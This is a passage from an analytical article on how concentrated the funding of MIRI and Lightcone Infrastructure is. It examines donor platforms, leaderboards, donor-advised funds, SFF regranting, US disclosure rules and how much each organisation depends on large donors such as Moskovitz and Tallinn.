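That total is probably a minimum for the campaign, because Lightcone also accepted money by other routes. Every.org handles cash, shares and cryptocurrency, but it keeps 1% of cryptocurrency gifts, and Lightcone invited people with large cryptocurrency holdings to arrange a direct transfer. British donors could get tax relief by giving through an intermediary charity. One supporter also found that an old payment page still worked, which seemed to surprise Habryka.

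Lightcone's own progress counter on LessWrong measured a different total, which included SFF's match of 12.5 cents per dollar. If the Every.org total left out the match and all of it qualified for matching, SFF would have added about $182,000, for a total of $1.64 million. That is above the level at which Lightcone expected to close but well short of $2 million. Gifts by other routes could have made up the difference.

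### What donation platforms show

The Every.org page lists donors' names and comments but not how much they gave, so readers can't tell large donors from small ones. In August 2026, the page included Dean Valentine, whom a separate list of Lightcone's donors shows as having given $50,000 in total.

The page doesn't explain who counts as a "supporter" either. The number could leave out anonymous donors or people whose gifts Lightcone added by hand. It also isn't clear whether a monthly donor counts once or every month. The mean of $21,100, which is the platform's total divided by its donor count, therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how much the average donor gave.

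Manifund publishes more detail, showing each comment on Lightcone Infrastructure's page next to the amount its author gave. An early copy of the page, from when the appeal had raised $82,005 of its $1 million goal, has comments from 20 donors, including Habryka and his colleague Rafe Kennedy. These 20 gave $16,369 in total, with a median of $200. The other 80% of the money came from people who didn't comment.

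In the 2025–26 campaign, too, most of the money came from people who didn't describe their gifts on LessWrong, although some commenters there described deciding whether they could afford $1,000. Donors on the site reported about a dozen gifts worth roughly $150,000, or about a tenth of the Every.org total, and $100,000 of that came from one couple.

The couple's $100,000 was 6.9% of the Every.org total, or 3.8% if the campaign raised $2.6 million, the most that SFF would match. The largest donor's share was at least that large, and would be larger if someone else gave more without mentioning it.

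### The donor leaderboard

The donor leaderboard on LessWrong is a better source for large gifts. Anyone who gives Lightcone more than $1,000 can claim an entry. In June 2026, it had 73 entries with amounts, totaling $4,425,501. Another 27 donors were listed only as having given at least $5,000.

| Donors on the leaderboard | Total given | Share of listed amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb | $1,000,000 | 22.6% |
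| Vitalik Buterin | $993,000 | 22.4% |
| The next eight | $1,428,690 | 32.3% |
| The 42 others who gave $5,000 or more | $960,210 | 21.7% |
| The 21 who gave less than $5,000 | $43,601 | 1.0% |

The effective number of donors is 8.4. The list leaves out SFF and Open Philanthropy, so this figure measures concentration among Lightcone's other supporters, nearly all of whom are individuals or couples.

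The leaderboard also leaves out most small donors. The 2024–25 campaign alone had about 600 donors, six times as many as the leaderboard lists. But adding 1,000 people who gave $300 each would lower McCaleb and Buterin's combined share only from 45% to 42%. The 27 donors whose amounts aren't given could change that share more, since any of them might have given far more than $5,000.

The entries have no dates, so they can't be assigned to campaigns, but they do show that the campaign totals leave out some of what individuals gave. The two recent campaigns raised about $3.5 million in total, counting only Every.org for the second. The listed donors gave almost $1 million more than that, and at least this difference must have come before the campaigns, between them, or by a route that Every.org doesn't count.

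McCaleb's and Buterin's totals also make it less certain that Tallinn was Lightcone's largest donor in 2025. Tallinn's gifts that year were at most 21% of donations. If McCaleb gave his whole $1 million in 2025, his share was 32%, and the effective number of donors for the year was between 3.1 and 9.6. He could just as easily have given it in 2024 or 2026. $1 million would have been up to 69% of the Every.org total for the 2025–26 campaign.

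The list overlaps considerably with MIRI's supporters, although each organisation has hundreds of donors. McCaleb, Buterin and two donors from MIRI's board, Blake Borgeson and Edwin Evans, together gave Lightcone $2,253,000, or 51% of the listed amounts. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave another $51,365.

Some of the other large donors are insiders. Habryka is fourth on the list with $290,750, which may include the salary he didn't take in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a board member, gave $70,000, and "The Grays", presumably the family of another board member, Matthew Gray, gave $139,104. These three entries make up 11% of the listed amounts.

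A listed donor may no longer support Lightcone. Mikhail Samin, for example, gave at least $5,000 and now recommends against donating.

### Is Lightcone's support broader than MIRI's?

Lightcone's 2024–25 campaign had about 70% more donors than MIRI's December 2025 campaign, and its mean gift was about a third smaller. MIRI's campaign had about 350 donors and a mean gift of $5,150. Both donor counts are approximate.

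The share of the work that such appeals pay for depends on how much each organization spends. In 2025, Lightcone spent about $5.3 million, excluding the interest it owed from the year before, and MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million.

| | MIRI, December 2025 | Lightcone, 2024–25 | Lightcone, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised from the public appeal | $1.80M | About $2.0M | $1.46M |
| Share of all 2025 spending | 25% | 38% | 28% |
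| Share of 2025 spending after venue income | 25% | 95% | 69% |

The MIRI column excludes SFF's match and the two large gifts of early 2026. The middle column could include some matching money, because Habryka's total has no breakdown. The last column would be higher if donors gave substantial sums outside Every.org.

The Lightcone and MIRI campaigns that ran at about the same time covered almost equal shares of each organization's total spending. But Lighthaven's customers paid for part of Lightcone's spending, which left only about $2.1 million of ordinary costs for donors to cover. An appeal of typical size could pay for most of that. MIRI has no comparable business, so the same amount of public support leaves it with a much larger gap.

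Habryka conceded that Lightcone relies mainly on substantial private donations, not on a huge number of very small ones. He was replying to a reader who complained that the title of the 2025 post, which asked people to toss Lightcone a bitcoin, seemed to be aimed at the wealthy. Lightcone's rewards for donors are also tied to large gifts: a T-shirt for $1,000, a plaque for $2,000 and a named structure on the campus for $20,000. A donor known as Drethelin, who gave $150,000, has a garden there.

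Habryka has estimated that LessWrong has between 3,000 and 30,000 active users, by the standards that social networks use. If all of Lightcone's 600 donors were among them, between 2% and 20% of active users gave. To raise $2 million equally from all active users, Lightcone would need between $67 and $667 from each. Few websites could persuade every reader to pay even $67, about the price of a magazine subscription, for something they can read for free.

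### Do individual donors free Lightcone from political constraints?

Lightcone blames political constraints for the loss of its institutional funders, so it argues that individuals have to fill the gap. A donor who doesn't answer to anyone can fund an organisation that a foundation considers bad for its own reputation. Habryka has also written that he intensely regrets having relied so much on Open Philanthropy.

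The sizes of the gifts partly support this argument. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants averaged $1.48 million a year, or 74% of what Lightcone needed from donors for 2026. McCaleb's gifts over the leaderboard's whole period total 50% of that need, and Buterin's total is almost the same. Losing either donor would probably hurt Lightcone less than losing Open Philanthropy did, but losing both could hurt it more.

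For the 2025–26 campaign, one can estimate how large a gift Lightcone could have lost before falling below the $1.4 million it needed to survive. If Every.org recorded all the gifts and SFF matched every dollar, a lost gift of *d* would also have cost Lightcone the match:

$$1.125\,(1{,}458{,}355 - d) = 1{,}400{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx 214{,}000$$

Lightcone could therefore have lost the couple's $100,000 and stayed open. Only four donors on the leaderboard, including Habryka, have given more than $214,000 in total. The margin would be wider if other gifts arrived outside the platform.

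The donor who gave $100,000 to the 2024–25 campaign decided not to give to the next one, partly because of doubts about Lightcone's conferences and "influence campaigns" and a dislike of its work for Democrats. (Lightcone had built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party.) Individual donors have political objections too, but this withdrawal cost Lightcone about 5% of a campaign, whereas Good Ventures' decision ended its largest source of regular grants.

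Individual donors protect Lightcone less if they tend to change their minds together. Habryka raises this concern about employees of the leading AI companies, who could soon have billions of dollars to give away. He doesn't want them to provide more than about 40% or 50% of Lightcone's funding, because people in one social circle often share beliefs and could all stop giving over the same disagreement. He makes an exception for safety staff at Google DeepMind, whom he considers more independent. One commenter replied that twenty or more employees with varied opinions would still be safer than a single foundation, and Habryka agreed.

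The same reasoning applies to McCaleb and Buterin, because a crash in cryptocurrency prices could affect both. Together they gave 45% of the total on the leaderboard, which is within the range where Habryka would start to worry if the money came from AI company employees. Their share of all Lightcone's funding must be lower, since the leaderboard leaves out SFF and many smaller donors. There is no sign that they coordinate their giving.

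Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank when it opened its December 2025 appeal for $2 million, which was meant to last a year. In late August 2026, its Every.org page listed no newer campaign. Unless Lightcone raised much more outside Every.org, or fees from Lightcone Commons cover part of its costs, it will probably need another appeal around December 2026.

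## What do anonymous gifts, donor-advised funds and regranting hide?

When outsiders can't identify a donor to MIRI or Lightcone, somebody else usually can. Who that is depends on how the money arrived.

Some donors are anonymous only to the public. The person who gave MIRI $2.9 million in early 2026 contacted MIRI first, so MIRI presumably knows who it was. MIRI will probably name the donor to the IRS on Schedule B of its tax return, but the public copy won't include the name.

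Other donors hide their identity from the charity too, for example by sending cryptocurrency from an unfamiliar address or by asking an intermediary to withhold their name. The charity then can't tell whether two such gifts came from the same person.

When a grant comes from a donor-advised fund (DAF), the charity often knows who recommended it, but the tax return lists the fund's sponsor, which is the legal donor. MIRI included DAF grants in the total for its December 2025 campaign but didn't publish how much they came to.

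Finally, a donor may give on another organization's advice, as with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) likewise describes its first support for MIRI, in 2016, as a $500,000 "grant recommendation", made despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. This kind of regranting can be more open than an ordinary gift, because the adviser often publishes the amount and sometimes its reasons.

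| How the gift arrived | Who knows the donor | Giver on the charity's full return |
|---|---|---|
| Donor anonymous to the public | Donor, charity and IRS | The donor |
| Donor anonymous to the charity | Donor and any intermediary | "Anonymous", or the intermediary |
| Through a donor-advised fund | Donor, sponsor and often the charity | The sponsor |
| On another body's recommendation | Anyone, if the adviser publishes its grants | Whoever made the payment |

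One gift can fit several rows. A donor can follow SFF's advice, pay through a DAF and ask for anonymity as well.

### A gift through a donor-advised fund

Suppose someone wants to give MIRI $500,000 in shares and uses a DAF.

1. In December 2025, the donor gives the shares to a sponsor. The donor can deduct their market value for 2025, within limits that depend on income, and owes no capital gains tax on them. The sponsor now owns the shares.
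2. The sponsor sells them and credits the donor's account. Its own Schedule B gives the IRS the donor's name if the gift is large enough to be listed.
3. In March 2027, the donor recommends a $500,000 grant to MIRI. The sponsor can refuse, but normally agrees if the recipient is an eligible charity.
4. The sponsor pays MIRI, which records a contribution for 2027. The donor gets no second deduction.
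5. The sponsor lists MIRI and the amount on Schedule I of its return, which covers US organisations that received more than $5,000 from it. MIRI lists the sponsor on Schedule B and counts the whole $500,000 as public support.

The donor's name and MIRI's name are therefore on separate schedules, in this case for different years, and nothing links them. Sponsors also complete Schedule D, but it gives only combined totals for all their accounts. One sponsor's 2024 return on GuideStar has a single programme entry for $283 million of grants on which its contributors could advise.

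Money can also pass through more than one sponsor. Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* reports that the foundation, a large DAF sponsor, received $925.6 million from another sponsor, National Philanthropic Trust, between 2022 and 2024. Someone tracing a charity's funding back through such a transfer would find a second sponsor instead of a person.

Private foundations are easier to follow because their annual return, Form 990-PF, lists the recipient of each grant. But if a foundation gives to a DAF sponsor, its return lists only the sponsor. Grantable also lists $10 million that the Silicon Valley foundation received in 2022 from Lightcone Foundation, presumably the unrelated organisation in Nevada. That money could then have gone to almost any charity.

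### SFF as an intermediary

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give, and it never owns most of the money they give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had received the money from Jaan Tallinn.

SFF has a DAF in its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes uses other DAFs. Survival and Flourishing Corporation handles grants from a separate Initiative Committee. A charity could therefore receive three gifts of Tallinn's money, each from a different legal donor.

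Fortunately, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes a list of its recommendations that names the person paying. These are the entries for Lightcone since the second half of 2021:

| Year | Tallinn | Tallinn's matching pledges | Other payers | Legal recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, second half | $380,000 | – | $500,000, The Casey and Family Foundation | CFAR |
| 2022 | $1,000,000 | – | – | CFAR |
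| 2023 | $2,143,000 | – | – | CFAR |
| 2024 | $2,433,500 | – | – | CFAR and Lightcone |
| 2025 | $661,000 | $650,000 | – | Lightcone |
| 2026 | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000, Dustin Moskovitz | Lightcone |

Tallinn's column totals about $6.8 million. CFAR, Lightcone's former fiscal sponsor, was the legal recipient until 2024. That year, CFAR received $1,920,000 and the new charity received $513,500. CFAR's amount includes a $1,720,000 Initiative Committee grant, which is almost certainly the $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate.

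The table also helps estimate Tallinn's share for 2023, a year for which the tax returns don't identify any donor. If he paid both of the 2023 recommendations by the end of December, he supplied about 25% of the contributions CFAR received that year.

In the last row, Moskovitz appears as the source of a grant almost as large as everything donors gave Lightcone in 2025, although his foundation had stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. The list names him personally and doesn't identify the legal payer. The payer's identity will determine whether the money counts as public support.

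The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.64 million in grants in its 2026 main round, more than twice the top of its original estimate. Some recommendations never become grants. For the 2025 round, SFF warned that Tallinn might not finalise those that proved too difficult or time-consuming.

SFF's advice can also influence gifts that aren't on its list. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* suggests that other donors with an extra $15 million give $180,000 of it to Lightcone. A donor who followed that suggestion would look like a new, independent supporter.

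### Tracing grants backwards

Since sponsors and foundations must name the organisations they fund, a reader can search their returns for MIRI, CFAR or Lightcone. Several commercial sites have indexed the returns by recipient. They turn up the following grants:

| Recipient | Legal giver | Amount | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR, 2022 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $4,153,800 | "Health" |
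| CFAR, 2022 | Founders Pledge | $1,461,000 | General support of Lightcone |
| CFAR, 2022 | BERI | $70,125 | Lightcone |
| CFAR, year unclear | Founders Pledge | $1,922,000 | Lightcone and coordination |
| MIRI, year unclear | Every.org | $24,134 | None |

Cause IQ lists three grants to CFAR for 2022, totaling $5,684,925, or 51% of CFAR's contributions that year. Tracing grants therefore reveals more about CFAR's funding sources than its own return does. But the largest grant's description is almost useless, and the grant can be traced back only to a donor-advised fund sponsor.

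SFF's account at the Silicon Valley foundation probably wasn't the source of all of the $4.15 million. From the second half of 2021 to the end of 2022, SFF recommended about $2.5 million for Lightcone, CFAR and other projects that CFAR hosted. Even if every dollar went through that foundation and arrived in 2022, $1.66 million would remain unexplained. Some of this could be late payments from early 2021, or Tallinn could have given it outside SFF's rounds. It could also have come from people with no connection to him.

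Founders Pledge, a charity that manages giving by entrepreneurs, seems to be another channel for Tallinn's giving. According to Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc*, Founders Pledge gave $1.097 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism's US charity for a grantmaking fund and three teams. In late 2023, SFF recommended $692,000, $166,000, $126,000 and $113,000 for those four recipients, exactly $1,097,000 in total. The $1,922,000 for Lightcone doesn't match SFF's list as closely, and it may include the $1,461,000 from 2022.

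A later list on Kindora shows 50 grants that Founders Pledge made in 2025, several for the same amounts as SFF's 2024 recommendations. Lightcone isn't on the list, which includes grants as small as $88,000, so the $513,500 that SFF recommended for Lightcone probably came by another route or in another year.

The copy of Lightcone's own return on Siviq shows a $170,000 grant for research in Europe in 2024 but doesn't name the recipient. SFF's 2024 list shows the same amount for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, with Lightcone as the receiving charity. So at least 11% of the contributions on Lightcone's first substantial return were probably Tallinn's money, passed on to another organization.

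Sponsors' returns reveal little about who funds MIRI. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute* mentions only $24,134 from Every.org, which passes on other people's gifts. SFF's list is much more informative, showing $546,000 from late 2022 and $341,000 from late 2023 for AI Impacts, a project inside MIRI. Those grants total $887,000, close to the $921,000 in restricted grants that MIRI recorded in 2023.

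Tallinn gave $725,000 of the $887,000, and the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, gave the other $162,000. If all the money arrived in 2023, Tallinn was responsible for 60% of MIRI's contributions that year, and MIRI's largest donor was paying for a project that MIRI hosted.

Two grant databases restrict access to details about CFAR's funders. GrantWatch has found 25 grants to CFAR from 13 funders between 2017 and 2022, but shows the names only to paying members. Impala's *Center for Applied Rationality* names three funders for 2025, including Good Ventures, but shows the amounts only to registered users. With time, a reader could find these details in the underlying tax returns, which are public. However, a donor-advised fund's sponsor doesn't name the person who recommended a grant on its Schedule I.

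### One donor with several names, several donors with one

MIRI's *Top Contributors* page, last updated in April 2026, shows how the same person can look like several donors. It lists SFF at $3,372,000, Tallinn at $1,631,447 and BERI at $1,101,000. Together they gave $6,104,447, more than Vitalik Buterin's $5,411,216, but the page lists Buterin ahead of all three.

Adding the three entries probably overstates what Tallinn gave, because other people have also paid for SFF grants, including Jed McCaleb, who gave $82,000 for AI Impacts in 2021. The totals also include matching funds that a donor's gifts attracted, so the same dollar can appear under two names. But keeping the entries separate makes MIRI's support look broader than it was.

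The page also gives totals for two of MIRI's board members, $639,196 for Edwin Evans and $510,492 for Blake Borgeson. But it lists only supporters who want recognition, and has no entry for Moskovitz or any anonymous donor. These omissions total about $30 million. Another copy of the page, with the same totals for the largest donors, counts 4,872 contributors in MIRI's history instead of 4,813. MIRI may have merged duplicate records.

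A sponsor creates the opposite problem, because one name can cover many people. If a sponsor supplies a share *s* of a charity's gifts, and *m* unconnected donors contributed equally to that share, the sum of squared shares should include:

$$m\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{s^2}{m}$$

Treating the sponsor as one donor makes that term *s*² instead. For CFAR in 2022, the Silicon Valley foundation's share was 37%. Counting that foundation, Founders Pledge and BERI as three donors gives an effective number of at most 6.4. If Tallinn was behind all three, the maximum falls to 3.8. If each sponsor passed on money from hundreds of people, CFAR's support could have been far broader than either figure suggests.

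SFF's 2025 recommendations list $2,508,000 for Lightcone, but $1,197,000 of that was for four fiscally sponsored projects run by other people. A reader of Lightcone's 2025 return could mistake the full amount for support of LessWrong and Lighthaven. Charities in this circle also fund one another. CFAR's *Official Records* lists MIRI among CFAR's recent funders, so adding the two charities' incomes together would count some gifts twice.

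### Disclosure rules and donor privacy

US law requires a private foundation to publish its large contributors as well as its grants, but a DAF sponsor has to publish only its grants.

In December 2017, the Treasury and the IRS issued Notice 2017-73, which proposed changing the public support test so that a charity would treat a DAF grant as coming from the person who funded the account. If the sponsor didn't identify that person, the charity would combine the grant with its other anonymous gifts and treat them all as coming from one donor. MIRI already does something similar when it counts the donors to its campaign.

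If Moskovitz gave his $10 million through a DAF, the proposal would cut MIRI's estimated public support percentage for 2026 from 81% to 32%, the same percentage as if he gave directly. The public still wouldn't learn any donors' names, but the percentage would better reflect how concentrated MIRI's funding is.

The Treasury and the IRS left that change out of the DAF regulations they proposed in November 2023. The proposed rules mainly cover which accounts count as DAFs and which payments from them are taxable.

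The Supreme Court strengthened donors' privacy in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California, where both MIRI and Lightcone are based, had required charities to give its attorney general a copy of Schedule B. The court ruled 6–3 that this violated the First Amendment, because the state had demanded far more information than it needed for its investigations. California had promised to keep the donor lists confidential but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The ruling didn't stop the IRS from collecting donors' names.

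Donors to these two organisations might want privacy for understandable reasons. An employee of an AI company could face trouble at work for funding MIRI's campaign to halt AI development. Someone known to hold millions in cryptocurrency may attract thieves, and nearly every rich donor gets requests for money. But people might reasonably want to know who funds these organisations, because charities receive a tax subsidy and MIRI uses its money to influence public policy.

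Measuring concentration doesn't require names, though. MIRI and Lightcone could each publish their ten largest gifts every year under consistent labels, such as "Donor A", and combine gifts they know came from the same person. Readers could then calculate most of the concentration figures while the donors stayed anonymous. This wouldn't help with donors whom the charities themselves can't identify.

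### How much could the missing names change?

The estimate of 2.4 effective donors for MIRI's $16.3 million of 2025–26 assumes that the anonymous donor of $2.9 million has no connection to the others. If the money came from Moskovitz, his share would rise from 61% to 79%, and the result would be:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(0.613 + 0.178)^2 + 0.099^2 + 0.111^2/350} \approx 1.6$$

The same calculation works for other possibilities:

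| Source of the anonymous $2.9 million | Largest donor's share | Effective number of donors |
|---|---|---|
| Someone unconnected to the other donors | 61% | 2.4 |
| Moskovitz | 79% | 1.6 |
| Tallinn | 61% | 2.2 |
| Thousands of people with small gifts | 61% | 2.6 |

The Moskovitz row is an unlikely case included as a stress test, since MIRI thanked him and the anonymous donor separately. The last row is also unlikely, because MIRI describes a single donor. The effective number of donors still stays below 3 in every row, because the largest donor is known and no fact about the second-largest can reduce his 61% share.

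Anonymity matters more for 2021, when the largest donor was an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. If the investor and Buterin were the same person, the effective number of donors would fall from at least 2.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. If the investor was a front for thousands of small donors, the number could be as high as about 35. Taken at face value, MIRI's announcement rules out both possibilities, because it names Buterin separately and describes the investor as one person who had given before.

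The investor could also be the anonymous donor of 2026, in which case their known gifts would total about $20 million. Moskovitz would still be well ahead with $25.9 million, made up of the $15.9 million MIRI credits to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he funds, and his own $10 million.

MIRI's records don't make clear who some of its donors are, whether any of them are connected, or which of them belong to effective altruism. The amounts are much clearer. Two gifts made up 79% of the money in 2021, and two gifts made up the same share in 2025–26.

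## Does relying on a few donors make the two organisations dependent?

A donor's share of a charity's funding is an imperfect guide to their power over it, since a donor who gives 60% may have no say in what the charity does and a much smaller donor may decide whether it survives the year. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation depends on an outsider to the extent that it needs what the outsider supplies, the outsider can decide who gets it and how they use it, and nobody else can supply it. The largest donor's share of funding is a rough measure of need. Judging dependence also requires knowing what the donor still controls after giving and who else would give.

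### How donors gain influence

Donors who can stop giving have influence even if they never threaten to, because the charity can foresee the effect of losing their money. Moskovitz has explained his influence over Open Philanthropy in nearly the same terms as Pfeffer and Salancik. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders for Open Philanthropy's more unusual causes, not from formal control. He said he would be happy to leave its board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less.

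Staff may also try to guess what a donor wants. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum discussion of the foundation's withdrawal from several causes, Moskovitz accepted another commenter's impression that his decisions had a "chilling effect" on people at Open Philanthropy, though he hadn't intended this and didn't work in its office. Outsiders can rarely detect this kind of influence. They wouldn't know, for example, if someone at MIRI dropped an article because it might annoy a funder.

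Funders can shape a charity's agenda by paying for some projects and not others. Lightcone Infrastructure has spent years building software that helps donors choose grants, but its past funders other than SFF were less keen on this than on its other work. Habryka also felt uncomfortable asking for money from Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Lightcone had run. Lightcone did less work on this software in 2025, largely because it lacked the money.

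Funders can also have more formal influence. Donors can restrict a gift to one project, as they did for AI Impacts at MIRI, and a lender such as Tallinn has legal rights that a donor lacks. Two of MIRI's donors vote on its board, but Pfeffer and Salancik saw board seats largely as something organisations offer to win outsiders' support, so a seat can also give the organisation influence over the donor.

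A donor may keep watching a charity long after giving it money. Moskovitz once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker so that he and Tuna wouldn't have to answer for its choices. His team told him this was naive, and he came to agree. People in San Francisco blamed the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although their only connection to him was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed him.

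Relying on a few donors matters more for Lightcone than for MIRI. Moskovitz has written that he doesn't want to discover that he paid for a platform used by someone he loathes. Lightcone's main products are a forum and a venue, Lighthaven, where outside organisations put on almost all the events. MIRI mostly publishes its own staff's views, so a donor who worries about speakers has much less to worry about there.

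### What limits their influence

Donors lose most of their leverage over an unrestricted gift once they have paid it. Mikhail Samin, the former donor who now recommends against funding Lightcone, says he knows people who regret their donations because of Lightcone's policies. Those donors can now only stop giving and warn others.

Lightcone has also shown some willingness to turn down donors' advice. The person who gave $100,000 to its 2024–25 campaign and nothing to the next one suggested splitting up the team and leaving one or two people to run LessWrong mostly in maintenance mode. A team member asked what else the donor would have Lightcone do, but added that Lightcone wouldn't necessarily follow the advice. One would expect this confidence towards someone who had supplied 5% of a campaign, so the reply is weaker evidence of how the team would respond to someone who supplied half.

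Reserves give a charity time to find other donors, but that time helps only if such donors exist and the charity looks for them. Moskovitz apologised to someone, probably Habryka, after hearing that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged him from finding other funders. If it did, Lightcone's dependence resulted partly from its funder's advice.

More donors may now be available. In late 2025, Habryka put the chance that Anthropic, an AI company, would go public in 2026 at about 35%. If it did, he expected its employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. The company was due to go public on 19 November 2026, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Even a tiny fraction of that money would reduce existing donors' leverage, although people who became rich by building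 advanced AI may not want to fund MIRI's campaign to stop it.

### What research on revenue concentration measures

Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang brought the Herfindahl–Hirschman index into research on nonprofits in 1991, and many studies have used it since. The usual argument for diversifying is that an organisation with several sources of money can survive the loss of one. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?* gives the example that losing a government contract may force a nonprofit to close if the contract was its only income, but not if it supplied half. But each source takes staff time to find and manage.

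The evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research* (Hung, 2019) explores the potential of meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Using this method, Hung and Mark Hager found that revenue diversification has a small positive effect on financial health, on average.

*Revenue composition and financial health* found instead that diversification worsened the finances of emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits, based on the tax returns of 11,335 of them from 2003 to 2020. It used difference GMM, a statistical method that measures changes within each organisation over time and uses earlier values to account for the effect an organisation's finances can have on its mix of revenue. The explanation may be that an organisation that does one thing for one type of funder is cheaper to run.

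Investors usually expect spreading money across assets to make their returns steadier but lower. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tested whether this trade-off applies to nonprofits' revenue and concluded that we shouldn't assume it does.

None of this reveals much about independence, partly because the index in these studies usually covers types of revenue, such as donations, sales and investment income, and not individual donors. A charity that lives entirely on gifts gets the same score whether it has one donor or ten thousand. MIRI's effective number of revenue types was about 1 in 2021, when two people gave most of the money. It rose to at least 1.9 in 2024, when contributions were only 39% of revenue:

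$$\frac{1}{0.39^2 + 0.61^2} \approx 1.9$$

By this measure, MIRI became more diversified because its donations collapsed. Lightcone's figure for 2025 was about 2.0, since it received almost equal amounts from donors and from Lighthaven's customers. The figure is useful for judging the risk of bankruptcy, but it would have been the same if one person had made all the donations.

Researchers concentrate on financial health because tax returns contain the data for it. Form 990 has lines for revenue, deficits and reserves, but no line for a grant a charity refused or a report it decided not to publish. To study autonomy, researchers would need grant agreements, board minutes and candid interviews, ideally from before and after a large donor arrived or left.

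### A withdrawal test

The test below compares how much MIRI and Lightcone need Moskovitz, who supplied the largest recent gift to each, by removing his money and calculating how long the rest would last. It assumes that MIRI ended 2025 with the $10 million it expected, and that Lightcone started 2026 with almost nothing, since it had less than a month's money when its campaign opened.

For Lightcone, the test includes the $1.46 million that Every.org recorded, SFF's match for it, and SFF's 2026 recommendations. The low figures apply if Tallinn withheld half of his ordinary grant and Lightcone earned none of his new matching pledge, and the high figures apply if he paid both in full.

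| | MIRI | Lightcone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost after venue income | $8M | $2M |
| Money without Moskovitz | $16.3M | $1.7M–$2.3M |
| How long it would last | 2 years | 10–14 months |
| Moskovitz's contribution | $10M | $3.0M |
| Money with Moskovitz | $26.3M | $4.7M–$5.3M |
| How long it would last | 3.3 years | 2.4–2.7 years |

MIRI could have operated until about the end of 2027 without Moskovitz's money. Lightcone would have run out of money between November 2026 and early 2027 unless it raised more, so his money more than doubles the time Lightcone can operate. Lightcone's figures are less certain, because SFF's recommendations don't always become grants and donors may have given more outside Every.org.

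MIRI's result holds up fairly well under other assumptions. At $10 million a year, the upper end of MIRI's projections, the $16.3 million would have lasted almost 20 months. Excluding the anonymous $2.9 million as well would have left enough for 20 months at MIRI's median budget or 16 months at $10 million a year. If MIRI started with closer to $8 million, as its later announcement implies, each of these periods would be two or three months shorter.

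Lightcone also has risks that the test leaves out. If it lost all its income from the MATS training programme and found no replacement, it would need $3.2 million a year from donors instead of $2 million. No plausible reserve would cover the $20 million campus loan if Tallinn called it in after a default, so losing his goodwill as a lender could be worse than losing Moskovitz as a donor.

The test so far covers only the case where Moskovitz never gave. If he gives once and then stops, MIRI keeps the $10 million, and he has little leverage until MIRI needs more. At $8 million a year, its money would last until spring 2029, but MIRI plans to hire, and with a larger budget the money would run out sooner. If the December donors gave $1.8 million every year, MIRI would eventually have to raise another $6.2 million a year to spend $8 million, or $8.2 million to spend $10 million. Few donors could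 cover either amount, so a gift that makes MIRI secure for three years could leave it more dependent afterwards.

Both organisations have already had their reliance on a few donors tested. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant brought its support to about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. Cryptocurrency donors then gave MIRI enough to operate for years. Lightcone kept LessWrong and the campus open when it lost funding from Open Philanthropy and FTX, but it postponed an interest payment and went a long time without raising salaries, which had started at about 70% of what staff could earn in industry.

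Habryka has also freely criticised Open Philanthropy, his former funder. In a discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview with him, he wrote that its overall effect had been bad and, with less confidence, that this was true even allowing for the constraints Good Ventures placed on it. This shows that he wasn't keeping quiet in the hope of regaining its funding, though he may have been less frank while Open Philanthropy was paying for much of his organisation.

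### Three meanings of independence from effective altruism

By the loosest definition, an organisation is independent of effective altruism if it doesn't rely on Coefficient Giving, the movement's main grantmaker. A stricter definition also rules out reliance on donors who identify with the movement. The strictest rules out reliance on anyone in the wider social circle of effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers, including people who would reject all three labels.

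Moskovitz is the hardest donor to classify under the narrow definition. He gave the 2026 money in his own name, and he has written that many of Coefficient Giving's staff disagree with him about whom to fund. A commenter in the forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* proposed dropping the phrase "OP is funding X", because Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, advised funders who could refuse its recommendations. Open Philanthropy also directed money from donors other than Moskovitz. Longterm Wiki reports that Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied $1.46 million of MIRI's $7.7 million grant in 2020.

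Distinguishing Moskovitz from Coefficient Giving is useful for identifying whose staff chose the grant, but much less useful for identifying who could cut off MIRI's largest source of money if angered, because he and Tuna still provide most of what the grantmaker distributes.

Moskovitz counts as an effective altruist donor by the second definition. The New York Times article quoted by Jacobine describes him as deeply involved in the movement. In his own comments, he worried about costs to the "EA brand" and hoped that more diverse funding would benefit "the general EA project". Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label", so she is closer to a supporter of the ideas than a self-described member.

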